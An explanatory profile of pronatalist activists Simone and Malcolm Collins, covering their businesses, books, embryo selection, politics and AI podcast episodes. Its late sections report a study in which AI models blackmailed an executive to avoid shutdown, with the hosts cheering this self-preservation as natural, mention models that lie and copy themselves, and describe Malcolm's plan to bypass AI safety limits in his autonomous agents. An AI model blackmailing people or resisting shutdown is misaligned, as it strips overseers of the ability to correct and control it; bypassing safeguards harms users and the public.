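# Simone and Malcolm Collins: careers, pronatalist activism and the turn to AI

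## Who are Simone and Malcolm Collins, and what did they study, build and write?

Simone Collins (born 1987) and Malcolm Collins (born 1986) are a married American couple who worked in start-ups and venture capital before they began campaigning for higher birth rates. Hope Not Hate, a British group that monitors the far right, calls them the best-known activists in the transatlantic pronatalist scene. Pronatalism is the view that birth rates are too low and that people, cultures or governments should act to raise them. The couple founded the non-profit Pronatalist.org and host a podcast, Based Camp, which now regularly covers AI. Simone ran for the Pennsylvania House of Representatives as a Republican in 2024. Their story also involves effective altruism and AI alignment. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it supplies much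 of the money and staff for AI safety. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend.

Friendly profiles usually begin with the couple's credentials. Mercator's *The pro-family power couple* credits them with companies on five continents that took in US$70 million a year, a private equity fund, strategy posts at top venture capital firms and the management of an elite retreat. Most of these claims have a factual basis but usually overstate it.

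### Malcolm: neuroscience, Stanford, ArtCorgi, Korea

Malcolm took a degree in neuroscience at the University of St Andrews and later an MBA at Stanford, according to Breen's May 2022 Entrepreneur profile, *The 'Bizarrely Authoritarian' U.S. Education System Inspired This Husband and Wife*. He calls himself a former neuroscientist, and accounts of his career also mention early work on brain-computer interfaces, devices that let neural signals control a machine. Of this neuroscience background, only the degree is well documented. Neither Breen nor D Magazine, which covered the couple's business plans in January 2017, names a laboratory, a research post or a paper. The business press could easily leave out a student placement or a short research job, so the omission doesn't show that he never worked in the field. But until a post or a publication turns up, "former neuroscientist" is best read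 as "has a neuroscience degree", which matters when he draws on that background in arguments about minds.

By the time Malcolm finished at Stanford in 2015, he and Simone had already started a company, ArtCorgi. Startup Beat's *ArtCorgi launches to allow art fans to commission unique pieces online* (2014) dates its founding to late 2013 and its public launch to January 2014. The site let customers order original pictures of themselves, their friends or their pets from up-and-coming artists, with a single round of review to keep the process short. In an interview with VentureBeat, Simone compared the customers to the Medicis, who commissioned art to display their position. The founders meant the pictures as a first step. On Wellfound, a start-up directory, they described a plan to sell every kind of online service through specialised storefronts that shared one pool of freelancers.

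ArtCorgi never came close to that size. Wellfound lists one funding round, $200,000 in May 2014, and Simone names the start-up investor 500 Startups as a backer in her Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Simone H Collins*. That autumn she promoted a spin-off called ArtCling in Jungleworks' *Simone Collins on How ArtCling is helping the On-Demand Customized Art Grow* (2014). A year later, a Korean headline already described Malcolm as the company's former chief executive. An undated directory entry, Craft's *ArtCorgi*, lists Lucia Garcia as chief executive and the firm as active. It is unclear whether the founders sold it, handed it over or let it decline.

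MDWiki's *Simone and Malcolm Collins* cites two reports from October 2015 that TheVentures, a Korean early-stage investor, had hired Malcolm, one of which gives his role as strategy director. The firm's founders, Changseong Ho and Jiwon Moon, had built the video-subtitling site Viki and sold it to the Japanese company Rakuten for $200 million in 2013. TheVentures says on its website that it has made more than 120 start-up investments since that sale. The job was real, but it was at one firm, whereas Mercator refers to firms in the plural. He cannot have given it his full attention for long, because D Magazine reports that the couple were taking advice on raising their own fund by the spring of 2016. Korea may have mattered more to him for another reason. In Clearer Thinking's *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Malcolm named it as the place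 where he started caring about falling birth rates.

### Simone: marketing, technology policy, Dialog

Simone graduated from George Washington University in 2010 with a business degree covering marketing, international business and fine arts, and earned a master's in technology policy from Cambridge in 2016. MDWiki takes those dates from LinkedIn and the election site Ballotpedia, so they probably come from Simone herself. Between the two degrees she was marketing director at HubPages, a site that published articles by amateur writers. According to her author biography on AbeBooks, she managed over 20,000 writers there, presumably contributors rather than staff. Wellfound also lists her as founder of Witan.io, a venture in "AI-assisted micro arbitration".

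Simone's most cited job is managing director of Dialog. Troy (2026), in *Peter Thiel's Least Secret Network Is Just One Small Part*, describes Dialog as an invitation-only network founded in 2006 by the investors Auren Hoffman and Peter Thiel. After Dialog left many internal records exposed online, Cameron and Almazova reported in WIRED's *Leak Exposes Members of Peter Thiel's Secretive 'Dialog' Society* that it holds off-the-record annual retreats for American officials, foreign government figures and technology executives. Simone had left the post by May 2022, when Breen wrote of it in the past tense, as Insider did that November.

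Dialog led to similar work. In Based Camp's *Our Attempt to Fix Education* (2023), Malcolm said that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, hired the couple to build a society of the same kind. He added that they did matchmaking for Future Forum, an event he attributed to the effective altruism community. By his account, then, the couple had done some work for that movement before they quarrelled with its views on AI.

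### Travelmax

The couple's main joint business came out of a search fund. In this model, developed at Stanford in the 1980s, a would-be manager raises a small pool of money from investors to pay for the search for a company to buy. Once the searcher finds a suitable private firm, the same investors get the first chance to fund the purchase. The searcher then runs the firm and tries to sell it at a profit. D Magazine reported in January 2017 that the Collinses had raised $600,000 from 17 investors, were making 20 to 50 cold calls a week, and wanted a business with annual revenue of $5 million to $50 million.

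They ended up with Travelmax. Private Equity Info's *Travelmax* describes a chain of travel companies that manages corporate travel, sells wholesale to travel agencies and books leisure trips. Its listed owner is Search Fund Partners, an investment firm. Breakthrough Success, a business podcast, says the couple co-founded the company. But a purchase seems much more likely, because search funds are meant to buy existing businesses and Altss, an investor directory, gives Travelmax's web address as that of Collins Family Ventures, the couple's fund. The headquarters were in Miami at first, with a second base in Lima. Simone's later biographies place the offices in Philadelphia and Lima and say the company specialised in travel for film and entertainment productions. Breen described the couple as still running it in May 2022, but what happened to it afterwards is unclear.

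Travelmax is also the most likely source of the US$70 million. Outsiders cannot check the figure because private American companies rarely publish accounts. Mercator's phrase, "pulled in", could refer to either the total value of bookings or the firm's own income. The two might differ by a factor of ten, because a travel agency passes nearly all of the money from bookings on to airlines and hotels and keeps a commission.

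### The Pragmatist's Guides

The couple began publishing books while running the travel company. The first, *The Pragmatist's Guide to Life*, was meant to help readers find their own answers to life's biggest questions, according to Breakthrough Success. Guides to relationships and sexuality followed. *The Pragmatist's Guide to Governance*, on sale by March 2023, covers governance in groups from high-school cliques to company boards, family offices and nations. *The Pragmatist's Guide to Crafting Religion* was out by May of that year, when Clearer Thinking put their total at five books.

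In each book, the Collinses take something most people inherit without much thought (a purpose in life, a way of dating, a faith) and ask what function it serves. They then treat it as something readers can redesign to serve that function better.

Clearer Thinking calls all five books bestsellers. Simone more carefully calls herself "a bestselling author (on Kindle)". Amazon ranks Kindle books in many narrow categories, so a book can earn the label with modest sales. The couple have also claimed on their podcast that one of the books "topped out" the Wall Street Journal's nonfiction list. MDWiki says the governance book was "briefly" on the list, citing the edition for the week ended March 25, 2023, but gives no rank. This is decent evidence that the book appeared on the list, but the only source for a first-place ranking is the couple themselves.

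*Crafting Religion* contains the argument behind much of their later thinking, which Malcolm explained to Greenberg. He said humans have evolved biological predispositions, or "firmware", overlaid by a mix of culture and religion that he calls a cultivar, which can change far faster than genes. Cultivars historically spread less by winning converts than by raising the fitness of the people who carried them, and he defines fitness strictly as the number of surviving children who stay in the culture. For example, Judaism and Islam both required washing centuries before medicine could explain why it helped. On this account, modernity is a new cultivar that draws people out of the older ones through prosperity and lowers their birth rates. Malcolm guesses that Christian and Jewish groups resist it best because they have lived with prosperity longest, much as bacteria with a long exposure to an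 antibiotic develop resistance.

The basic arithmetic here is sound. If women in a group have *n* children each and a share *r* of those children stay, the group multiplies by *nr*/2 every generation, ignoring converts and early deaths. A group whose women have six children each grows rapidly, by a factor of 1.5, even if half the children leave, while one with two children per woman only keeps its size if they all stay. A demanding religion can therefore lose many of its young people and still outgrow a less demanding one.

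The historical claims are much weaker. Christianity and Islam are the world's two largest religions, and both won enormous numbers of converts, Christianity doing so across sub-Saharan Africa within the last century or so. Greenberg also objected that the countries he found with the highest birth rates, Niger, Angola, Mali and Uganda, are a mix of Muslim and Christian. Malcolm replied that poverty and low female education raise birth rates whatever the religion, and that his theory is about what happens once a country is rich. That restriction is fair, but Italy, Spain and Germany then count against the theory, because they have Christian histories, have been rich for generations and have had birth rates far below replacement for decades. He could answer that devout minorities in those countries still have large families, but that would be circular, since he would be identifying resistant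 groups by their birth rates and then using their resistance to explain those birth rates. He presented the exposure story as a guess, and it deserves about that much weight.

### The foundation and the school

As well as writing books, the couple set up the Pragmatist Foundation, a non-profit that Simone describes as "dedicated to helping the world think more pragmatically". Its visible output is mostly their books. The Collins Institute for the Gifted is a more ambitious project, and Simone says on her forum profile that it takes most of her attention.

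Both founders trace the school to their own education. A court sent Malcolm to a wilderness programme for troubled teenagers, and Simone excelled on paper while deeply unhappy. They told Breen that ordinary schools apply to every child the supervision that only the worst-behaved need. Their alternative covers the middle-school and high-school years. Malcolm laid out the mechanics on Based Camp:

- The curriculum is a tree of small units, like the skill tree in a video game, and passing a unit's test opens the units above it.
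- Under each unit sits a list of links to videos, articles and notes. Students vote on which helped, and the votes of those who did well on the test count for more.
- A student must earn a minimum number of credits each semester. Tests in a neglected subject pay extra, and the further behind the student is, the more they pay.
- Students who fall short of the minimum leave the school.

Students have no regular teachers. They book tutors when they want them, and a "proctor" checks on their friendships and social goals. Anyone three or more years ahead in a subject can pitch projects to prominent people in the field, an arrangement Malcolm calls "democratized nepotism". Simone measures success by whether graduates can support themselves. She told Breen that the long-term aim is a fully publicly funded alternative for the most self-motivated fifth of students.

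In May 2022 the Collinses planned a first class of probably no more than eight students. By July 2023 Malcolm could cite a mentor network and a partnership with the 1517 Fund, which backs companies started by high-schoolers, but he still described much of the system as something they hoped to build. The school has demonstrably produced only a detailed design and a list of contacts, as public accounts of it do not yet include enrolment figures, test results or graduates.

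Even with students in place, the school's design would make success hard to measure. Breen reports that the school would improve through rigorous A/B testing, giving two groups of students different versions of a lesson. Eight students can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. The result would pass the usual 5 per cent test of significance only if every student in one group beat every student in the other, which chance alone produces in 2 of the 70 splits. A bigger intake would fix that but not the problem with the credit rule, under which students who cannot motivate themselves go back to public school. Those who remained would look impressive even if the teaching method did nothing for them.

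## How did they become the public face of pronatalism, and what did their politics achieve?

The couple's campaign for higher birth rates had already attracted substantial funding while the school was still mostly a design. It is unclear exactly when they founded Pronatalist.org, but it was running by the second half of 2022, because it appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022). The fund lists $482,000 for its general support, including a $50,000 advance, from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype and is now a leading funder of AI safety. The Pragmatist Foundation was the receiving charity.

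This was the sixth largest of the 28 grants listed, just below the Fund for Alignment Research's $524,000. The selection process partly explains why a birth-rate campaign appears among so many AI groups. Six recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each recommender. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the grant is poor evidence that AI safety people in general liked the idea. The fund warns that some listed grants may fall through, but this one probably didn't, since an anonymous online summary of a 2024 Guardian report, *Mass production of genetically selected humans*, mentions significant funding from Tallinn.

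In his Effective Altruism Forum profile, *Malcolm Collins*, Malcolm says Pronatalist.org exists to preserve "the EA sociological profile in the face of demographic collapse". He thinks effective altruism may die out because it lowers the birth rate of the kind of people it appeals to. On Clearer Thinking, Simone gave a broader aim, "future diversity and plurality", and said the couple weren't asking for endless population growth. The two aims are compatible, but critics have asked ever since whether the couple want more children in general or more from people like themselves.

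### "Intentionally cringe"

According to Michigan Public (2025), the couple courted reporters by being "intentionally cringe" and told them they had used data to curate the family's image. Malcolm told Greenberg they did this because mainstream culture suppresses rival cultures by calling them weird, and a family that embraces the label is harder to shame. He told The Independent that ultra-Orthodox Jews and rural conservatives keep their birth rates high partly because they "almost engineer conflict" between their children and the dominant culture.

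It succeeded in getting attention. The Telegraph, The Washington Post and The Guardian all profiled them, and the BBC calls them the "poster children for pronatalism" after five years of interviews and photoshoots at home. Reporters writing about birth rates need a family to photograph, and few demographers can offer one. The attention also brought unfavourable coverage. Mahdawi (2023), in *'Hipster eugenics'*, asked why the media was cosying up to them, and a Guardian profile the next year described Malcolm slapping his son in front of the reporter.

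### The case for more babies

Their argument starts with how low fertility compounds over generations to shrink a population, just as high fertility compounds to let a religion outgrow its neighbours. At *f* children per woman, 100 people will have roughly 100 × (*f*/2)³ great-grandchildren. Malcolm put South Korea's rate at 0.7 or 0.81, which gives 4.3 or 6.6 great-grandchildren. The arithmetic is right if the rate stays constant.

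The American figure is much shakier. In a written follow-up, Simone said that 100 Americans would have 3.7 great-grandchildren if fertility kept falling as fast as it did from 2010 to 2020, when it dropped by 15.9 per cent to 1.64. If it stayed at 1.64, they would have 55. Most of the predicted collapse therefore comes from assuming that one decade's decline will continue for several generations. The couple justify this by saying that Korea's rate has not reached a lower limit and that America is about where Korea was in the 1990s.

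Greenberg pointed out that the United Nations expected world population to grow to 10.4 billion by 2100. Simone replied that nearly all of this growth comes from a few poor African countries, and that rich countries would be relying on those countries remaining poor. Her reply is fair, because growth in the world's population doesn't help a town that has no young workers.

The argument is weakest on economics. Malcolm says that developed economies grew because the number of workers rose exponentially while output per worker rose roughly linearly. Governments and cities borrowed in the expectation of more growth, and debt magnifies losses once an economy shrinks. When Greenberg objected that steady percentage growth in productivity is also exponential, Malcolm said it was slow enough to look linear beside population growth. But American output per head has grown by nearly 2 per cent a year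 for well over a century, faster than the population.

An economy can keep growing if productivity rises faster than the population shrinks. With 30-year generations and no immigration, a fertility rate of 1.64 eventually shrinks a population by about 0.7 per cent a year, which ordinary productivity growth can offset. A rate of 0.7 shrinks it by about 3.4 per cent a year, which is probably too fast. Malcolm's argument is therefore good for Korea but weak for the United States, at least for now. Ageing adds to the problem in both countries, because fewer workers have to support more pensioners. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* identifies this worry as the one behind the movement's economic case.

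Malcolm nevertheless put the chance of a new dark age at 99 per cent. He imagines something like Roman Gaul, with failing supply chains and decaying infrastructure, except that the struggling governments would have nuclear weapons. Greenberg pointed out that Japan has aged and stagnated without collapsing this way. Malcolm answered that Japan can carry its debts only because the rest of the world still functions, which may be true but doesn't justify an estimate close to 99 per cent.

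The couple also fear a cultural loss. They told UnHerd (2023) that their main opponent is a "global monoculture" of long working hours and tiny families. Simone expects small groups such as the Jains, the Parsis and dozens of Native American peoples to disappear within a century. The couple paid a researcher to analyse a large survey by Greenberg, and Malcolm says that large families correlated with hostility to outsiders rather than with religiosity. He thinks this hostility is partly heritable, and worries that future generations will be less open-minded if open-minded people have few children.

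The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried, because liberal cultures are good at winning converts. Simone replies that if converts then have no children, each generation loses the people who were easiest to convert. Her argument works if openness to conversion is heritable, but the process would be slow. Malcolm himself cites Iran, where he says births per woman fell from 6.5 to 2.5 between the 1980s and 2010. That cultural change was far too fast for genetic selection to explain. Over the next century, persuasion could easily matter more than inheritance.

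The couple say they are acting early so that governments won't resort to coercion. Malcolm predicted policies like those in *The Handmaid's Tale* within 25 years, starting in authoritarian countries. France tried a version of this after the First World War, when it banned contraceptives and abortion without changing the fertility trend. The Collinses don't expect much from cash incentives either. Malcolm said Hungary had spent 5 per cent of its GDP in a year to raise fertility by about 1.6 per cent.

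Their alternative is to help people who already want big families. If a third of a group has no children and a third has two each, the remaining third must average just over four to keep the group's size steady. Malcolm would therefore rather persuade parents of four to have seven than persuade childless people to have children. He and Simone want a culture that gives parents of big families status, and looser rules on things like car seats, which make it hard to fit a third or fourth child in a car.

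He also likes to point out how few families this would take. If the couple had eight children, and each descendant did the same, the eleventh generation would number 8¹¹, or 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive today. But if half of each generation left the culture, the eleventh would have about 4 million members.

### Embryo selection and the charge of eugenics

Simone told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she needs IVF to have children (*This controversial Montco couple wants to repopulate the earth*, 2024). IVF also allows embryo selection, in which parents choose which embryo to implant after genetic tests that estimate disease risk or traits. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each embryo, and a company adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score. The couple used embryo selection for their third and fourth children. They considered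 the risk of diseases such as cancer but put IQ first, according to Hope Not Hate's *Breed or Die*.

Selecting embryos by predicted IQ would probably produce a small gain. Suppose a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in IQ between people, leaving most of it outside the parents' control. Siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores, so the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos is 15 × √(0.1/2), or 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos would score about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, a gain of about five points.

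Malcolm told an undercover reporter that he and Simone would never choose "a child that is less privileged in IQ than either of us". No test of this kind can guarantee that. Malcolm himself had explained to Greenberg that polygenic scores are good at predicting averages over thousands of people but poor at predicting how one person will turn out. Parents choosing an embryo are trying to predict one person. The Independent reported that the couple also hope to have all 14 of their embryos implanted, in which case the tests would mainly determine the order of the births.

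Malcolm links all this to "dysgenics", the idea that genes linked to intelligence are becoming rarer because the people who carry them have fewer children. As evidence he cited a study in which the average IQ of American students fell by 0.2 points a year. Hope Not Hate found that the study attributes the fall to wider access, since about 10 per cent of young people went to university in 1940 and about 60 per cent do now. That alone could explain the fall. If universities took only the highest scorers, the average student would have had an IQ of about 126 in 1940 and would have one of about 110 now, with no change in the population. That is a drop of 16 or 17 points, and a fall of 0.2 points a year since 1940 comes to about 16. Real universities never selected that strictly, so this is an upper limit on the effect of wider access, but the study still doesn't show that genes linked to intelligence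 are becoming rarer.

Critics call the whole approach eugenics. The legal scholar Kimberly Mutcherson told Prospect that some people want "more of certain types of people in the world", and that IVF lets them control this. Malcolm replies that eugenics means a state or social group "attempting to force genetic choices on an entire population", and that parents choosing among their own embryos force nothing on anyone.

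He is right that force makes a large moral difference, and that a couple at a fertility clinic is different from a state sterilising its citizens. But eugenics has always covered more than force. Early eugenicists also urged people they considered superior to marry young and have large families, which is uncomfortably close to a campaign aimed at successful parents. His definition is therefore a better defence of the couple's embryo testing than of their activism.

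### The donor who wasn't

The evidence about that activism comes largely from Harry Shukman, a journalist who worked undercover for Hope Not Hate. For its wider investigation, he spent six months posing as "Chris", a rich investor interested in far-right projects. The Collinses knew him as Christopher Morton, a philanthropist who might support their charity. He spoke to them by video in September 2023 and met them for lunch in London in October. Hope Not Hate's *Unravelling Westminster's secret influence network* recounts that in November he joined a dinner the couple organised for "pronatalists and luminaries".

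On the September call, Malcolm said that they tell reporters the campaign isn't just for elites, "but, in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later explained by email that he meant marketing, because ideas reach the rest of society through influential people. That is a plausible reading of the remark, but it doesn't explain why he said on the same call that these influential people "are also the people we want having kids".

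Shukman also asked for their ideas about a pronatalist city-state. The couple responded with a 15-page slide deck, according to the opening of the Guardian's report, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. In *The Next Empire*, they propose a state that allows any medical research with informed consent and makes possible the "mass production of genetically selected humans". A single ruler, the Executor, controls the laws. Three officials called Wards choose the Executor unanimously every four years, and any two of them can replace the Executor at any time. Each Ward has a different electorate:

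- For the Ward of the Present, citizens' votes depend on the taxes they have paid minus what the state has spent on them.
- For the Ward of the Future, votes depend on the net contribution of the citizens they have raised, coded or founded, plus half that of those citizens' own recruits.
- Past Executors elect the Ward of the Past.

"Coded" and "founded" are there because AIs and companies count as citizens. An AI can even be Executor. A company whose AIs paid most of the taxes could therefore dominate the first two electorates, and two Wards are enough to replace the ruler. The deck doesn't address this problem. People who cost the state more than they contribute form a separate class whose treatment the Executor decides, and the deck describes the system as "pressuring non-productive citizens to leave the country".

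It is unclear how seriously the couple took the plan, since people exaggerate when they pitch to rich strangers, but they put their names and biographies on it. The plan ties political power to productive offspring far more directly than anything they said to Greenberg. It also gives the state a role in deciding which people are worth having, which Malcolm's definition of eugenics was supposed to rule out.

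The couple later complained about Shukman's methods. In *Revealed*, a Spectator article hostile to Hope Not Hate, Simone told Power (2025) that he had won her trust by sending a photograph of a passport in Morton's name. The magazine says it has seen the email and the image. Hope Not Hate stands by the investigation and calls the allegation that he used a fake passport "highly libellous". If the allegation is true, Shukman may have broken the law, but the recordings would be no less accurate. In his reply about elites, Malcolm disputes what his words meant but not that he said them. Power's objection to guilt by association is more persuasive. White nationalist killers have complained about birth rates, but so have the OECD and the government of Japan.

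### The race in the 150th District

Channel 4 broadcast a documentary about Shukman's undercover work on 21 October 2024 (the date given in Tomlinson's *Did HOPE Not Hate Break the Law in Their New Documentary?*). Two weeks later, Simone stood for election as the Republican candidate for Pennsylvania's 150th House District, in the Philadelphia suburbs. Her opponent was Joe Webster, an Air Force veteran and the first Democrat elected there since 1990.

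The political ambition came from Malcolm. His grandfather, who had been a Republican congressman from Texas, taught him that one's forties are for politics. Simone ran because they thought a woman would be more electable. She told the Inquirer that they are essentially "interchangeable" and sign emails with each other's names, depending on which of them the recipient will like better.

Much of Simone's platform was ordinary Pennsylvania Republicanism. She supported lower taxes and smaller government, and wanted public money to follow children to private schools or homeschooling. Webster said this school policy would make school funding untenable. Less conventionally, Simone opposed parental leave, preferring that employers let parents work from home or bring babies to the office, and promoted AI as a way to make government more efficient.

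Simone Collins faced no primary opponent, and by June she had reported only a few donations, including $10,000 from herself. An anonymous summary of the Guardian's report describes the campaign as an experiment in low-cost tactics that could sway swing districts. The district seemed a reasonable place to try them, since 43 per cent of voters were registered as Democrats, 38 per cent as Republicans and 18 per cent as neither.

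Webster won by 22,359 votes to 15,624, or 58.9 per cent to 41.1. He had taken 58.6 per cent against a much less famous Republican two years earlier, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania House of Representatives District 150 candidate surveys, 2022*. Republicans got between 38.6 and 40.7 per cent in three other Montgomery County districts that Democrats won in 2024, the 146th, 151st and 152nd. Simone did about as well as an ordinary Republican would have, so if her fame, her tactics or the scandal moved many votes, the effects cancelled out.

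### Medals and conferences

The Collinses remained interested in government after losing. In April 2025 The New York Times reported that White House aides had been meeting advocates of higher birth rates, and the couple told the paper that they had sent the administration several draft executive orders. One would create a "National Medal of Motherhood" for women with six or more children, according to Common Dreams, which noted that fascist regimes had given similar awards. Raw Story's *New 'Motherhood medal' pitched to Trump once 'picked up steam'* mentions that France has had such a medal since 1920, so the idea isn't only fascist. It also follows from the couple's theory that status works better than cash and that the parents worth encouraging already have large families. It is unclear whether the White House adopted any of the drafts.

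The movement they speak for has grown more organised, though they fit awkwardly in it. They spoke at its main gathering, the Natal Conference, in Austin, Texas, in 2023, and the conference has since become annual. The organiser, Kevin Dolan, is an activist in a far-right Mormon movement, and the white nationalist Jared Taylor attended as a guest. Malcolm told Hope Not Hate that he hadn't known Taylor would be there, that they never turn down a speaking opportunity, and that racists won't change their minds unless they hear other ideas. He claims to have talked several extremists out of their views but declined to name any.

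The Collinses have also mocked ethno-nationalism on their podcast, but on the same podcast they recommended a book in which Edward Dutton argues that Black children do worse at school for genetic reasons. Malcolm said they hadn't known about the passage and regretted the endorsement. Their differences with the religious right are clearer. They practise "techno-puritanism", a religion they invented, and they promote IVF to a movement that draws many of its largest families from churches that consider discarding an embryo a grave wrong.

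## What is Based Camp, and how did AI become a regular subject on it?

Based Camp is a video podcast in which the couple talk to each other and sometimes to a guest. Malcolm usually brings the topic and does most of the talking, while Simone questions him or looks things up. Their 2023 episode list begins on 8 May, when they released four episodes, about communism, gender, female puberty and the time they angered weightlifters on Twitter. At first a new one appeared every two days or so. By mid-August they were releasing one every weekday, and the list has no gaps between 16 August and 26 September. They were releasing episodes at the same pace in spring 2025, but the average length had grown from 33 minutes to 47. That adds up to nearly four hours a week, and paying subscribers get extra episodes.

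The Collinses mostly discuss dating, sex, religion, birth rates and internet subcultures. In six weeks of 2025 they covered Chinese marriage law, the fall of the message board 4chan, Opus Dei and the mail-order brides of the Old West. Guests have included the economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan, and Raw Egg Nationalist, a pseudonymous writer of the new right.

In *Our Political Philosophy* (2023), the couple called their politics "Bull Moose Republicanism", after Theodore Roosevelt. They think institutions do more harm as they grow, because economic pressure stops restraining them, and they said they were as hostile to Google and Facebook as to the American government. They want the state to break up concentrations of power. They most often criticize the progressive "urban monoculture", which they say survives by recruiting other people's children.

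### From speculation to taking sides

AI came up on the first day, when the couple asked in the communism episode whether AI could make communism work. Later that May they discussed what religion an AI might arrive at if it could question its own goals, whether people would leave human partners for artificial ones, and whether AI would make the lower classes obsolete. In these loose conversations about the future, they weren't arguing against anyone in particular. The hosts also had AI write many of the show notes, some of which opened with a warning that "an evil AI" had written them for search engines.

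On 17 August 2023 Brian Chau, a young commentator, came on the podcast to talk about the Alliance for the Future, a new think tank that aimed to prevent excessive AI regulation. He and the Collinses went through possible motives for banning AI and rebutted "doomer" arguments, which hold that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. The episode's title was a question about how to protect AI "from those it will replace". Chau returned a month later to discuss the love lives of young people on the alt-right.

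On 7 September the couple released "AI Safety Orgs are Going to Get Us All Killed!", in which Malcolm argued for faster development of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks). He and Simone debated the odds of extinction. On 25 September Greenberg, who had interviewed them about birth rates, predicted that AI would bring propaganda bots, floods of spam and highly addictive personalised content, but also great advances in medicine.

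Around October, Malcolm described a quarrel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. A video-download site lists the 43-minute episode, *Malcolm Got in a Heated Argument With Eliezer Yudkowsky at a Party*, with 2,600 plays after ten months. That is a small audience for people with so much press coverage, though the count may cover only one site. It is also a poor guide to the show's current audience, for which reliable figures are hard to find.

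Malcolm had therefore taken his position within five months of the launch. AI still made up only a small part of the schedule afterwards. It was the main subject of three of the 30 episodes between mid-August and late September 2023, and of two of the 30 between 21 March and 1 May 2025, though it came up in at least three others.

The 2025 episodes were more concrete. One covered Replicator, an American military programme to mass-produce autonomous drones. Another discussed whether big AI companies or the people using their models would capture the profits, and its title called a "God King Sam Altman" unlikely. The couple had also turned against effective altruism, a movement for which they had once done matchmaking. On 31 March they accused its Californian community of drawing women into a cycle of exploitation, and the next day they announced pronatalism's "triumph" over the movement.

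Later that year the Collinses devoted an episode to *Agentic Misalignment*, a study in which the AI company Anthropic gave models control of a fictional firm's email, including messages showing that an executive planned to shut them down. Most of the leading models tried to blackmail the executive. The episode probably dates from the autumn, since Simone was reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025.

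Malcolm read the models' reasoning aloud with delight, and Simone said they were all cheering for Claude, Anthropic's model. Both hosts treated the blackmail as what any person would do when threatened with death. Malcolm was much harsher about the humans, saying Yudkowsky had never properly educated himself and joking about AIs arranging his death. In another episode from about the same time, on models that lie and copy themselves, Malcolm said that if AI looked likely to take over, he wanted to be sure he wasn't "one of the voices antagonizing it".

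The show notes for search engines were meant to bring in human listeners. In February 2026 he addressed AIs directly, in a special episode of *Based Camp* that lasts two and a quarter hours and presents a religious tract written for them.

By the middle of 2026 the Collinses were also bringing AI into the show's older arguments. *Does AI Make Communism Feasible?*, subtitled "A Far Right Debate", returned to the question from the first day. The couple asked whether abundance would solve communism's problems with incentives and information, or whether bad actors and bureaucracy would ruin it again. *How AI Revolutionized Terrorism* covered research by Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University. Former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told her it had used ChatGPT, Claude and other leading models in its operations.

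In *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?* the couple described opposition to AI as "Woke 3.0". They said it had become more central to left-wing online spaces than race, trans issues or immigration, and cited the video-maker Hank Green's public apology for using ChatGPT. Their description may fit some of the online anger, but it doesn't fit the AI safety movement, which is much older. Malcolm himself complains that Yudkowsky is still worrying about the AIs he imagined in the 1990s.

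### Hard EA and the refused grant

The couple responded to effective altruism, the movement they had left, with "Hard EA", short for hard effective altruism. Malcolm Collins promotes it and its website, HardEA.org, as a pragmatic alternative to benevolence practised mainly as signalling. It takes one of its premises from the birth-rate campaign, that cultures which don't reproduce die out, however kind they are. It is unclear how much Hard EA does beyond publishing these arguments.

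In the episode on blackmail, Malcolm said they had also applied for an AI grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn had supported Pronatalist.org. By his account, the fund asked what safety protocols he would use, and he replied that he would use them only if he got the grant, because he wanted to release his work quickly. The fund turned them down, which he presented as freeing him from having to follow any protocols.

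Simone's explanation was that they didn't live in "the right Berkeley based group house". That seems unlikely, because the fund had backed their birth-rate campaign while they lived on the other side of the country. Malcolm's reply is enough of an explanation, because a funder that exists largely to reduce the dangers of AI had asked about precautions and he had offered them in exchange for money. He was telling the story for laughs, though, and people at the fund may remember the exchange differently.

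### What RFAB.ai does

The couple's AI product is RFAB.ai, short for Reality Fabricator. When they recorded the blackmail episode, visitors could play interactive stories on it and use its tools to help invent new ones. Some users had already written sexual scenarios, which amused the hosts. Malcolm invited donations to the couple's non-profit and said he was now open to investors in the AI projects.

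He was mainly interested in autonomous agents, which he was still building. He wanted an agent to have its own personality and interests and to act without waiting for a prompt, as an ordinary chatbot does. It would read Reddit, post on forums, phone people and even get a job. He planned to offer the agents to the show's community first. He also planned to get around some of the safety limits that AI companies build into their models, and admitted that the fund would never have accepted this.

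By spring 2026 anyone could sign up for an agent. Reality Fabricator's *Autonomous AI Agents* explains how one runs:

1. The software puts the agent's personality, its goals and its last 50 memories into a prompt.
2. It sends the prompt to a language model that the user has chosen.
3. It scans the reply for commands, such as an instruction to send an email or search the web, and carries them out.
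4. It saves the results as new memories and starts again after an interval of the user's choosing, often 30 seconds to five minutes.

"Continuous thinking" is therefore a series of separate requests to a model that another company built. This is a normal way to make an agent, and a small team can do it, but OpenAI or Anthropic could disable much of the product by withdrawing access. The site also advertised older models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, although the blackmail study that the couple had discussed months earlier already used their successors.

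Much of the advertising is unreliable. Reality Fabricator has listed both "20+" and "70+" actions for its agents on the same page. It says that users' data never leaves their devices unless they choose to save it online, but it keeps the agents' memories in a database, routes their email through Amazon and sends every prompt to a model provider. *Build Autonomous AI Agents That Work 24/7* calls the site the only platform whose agents make real phone calls, but those calls run on Vapi, a company that sells AI phone calls to other developers.

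The free allowance wouldn't keep most agents running all day, either. The more generous version is 50,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. If each cycle uses 2,000 tokens at the standard rate, the allowance covers 25 cycles. At one cycle every 30 seconds, the agent would stop after about 12 minutes. Only the free DeepSeek model could run all day at no charge.

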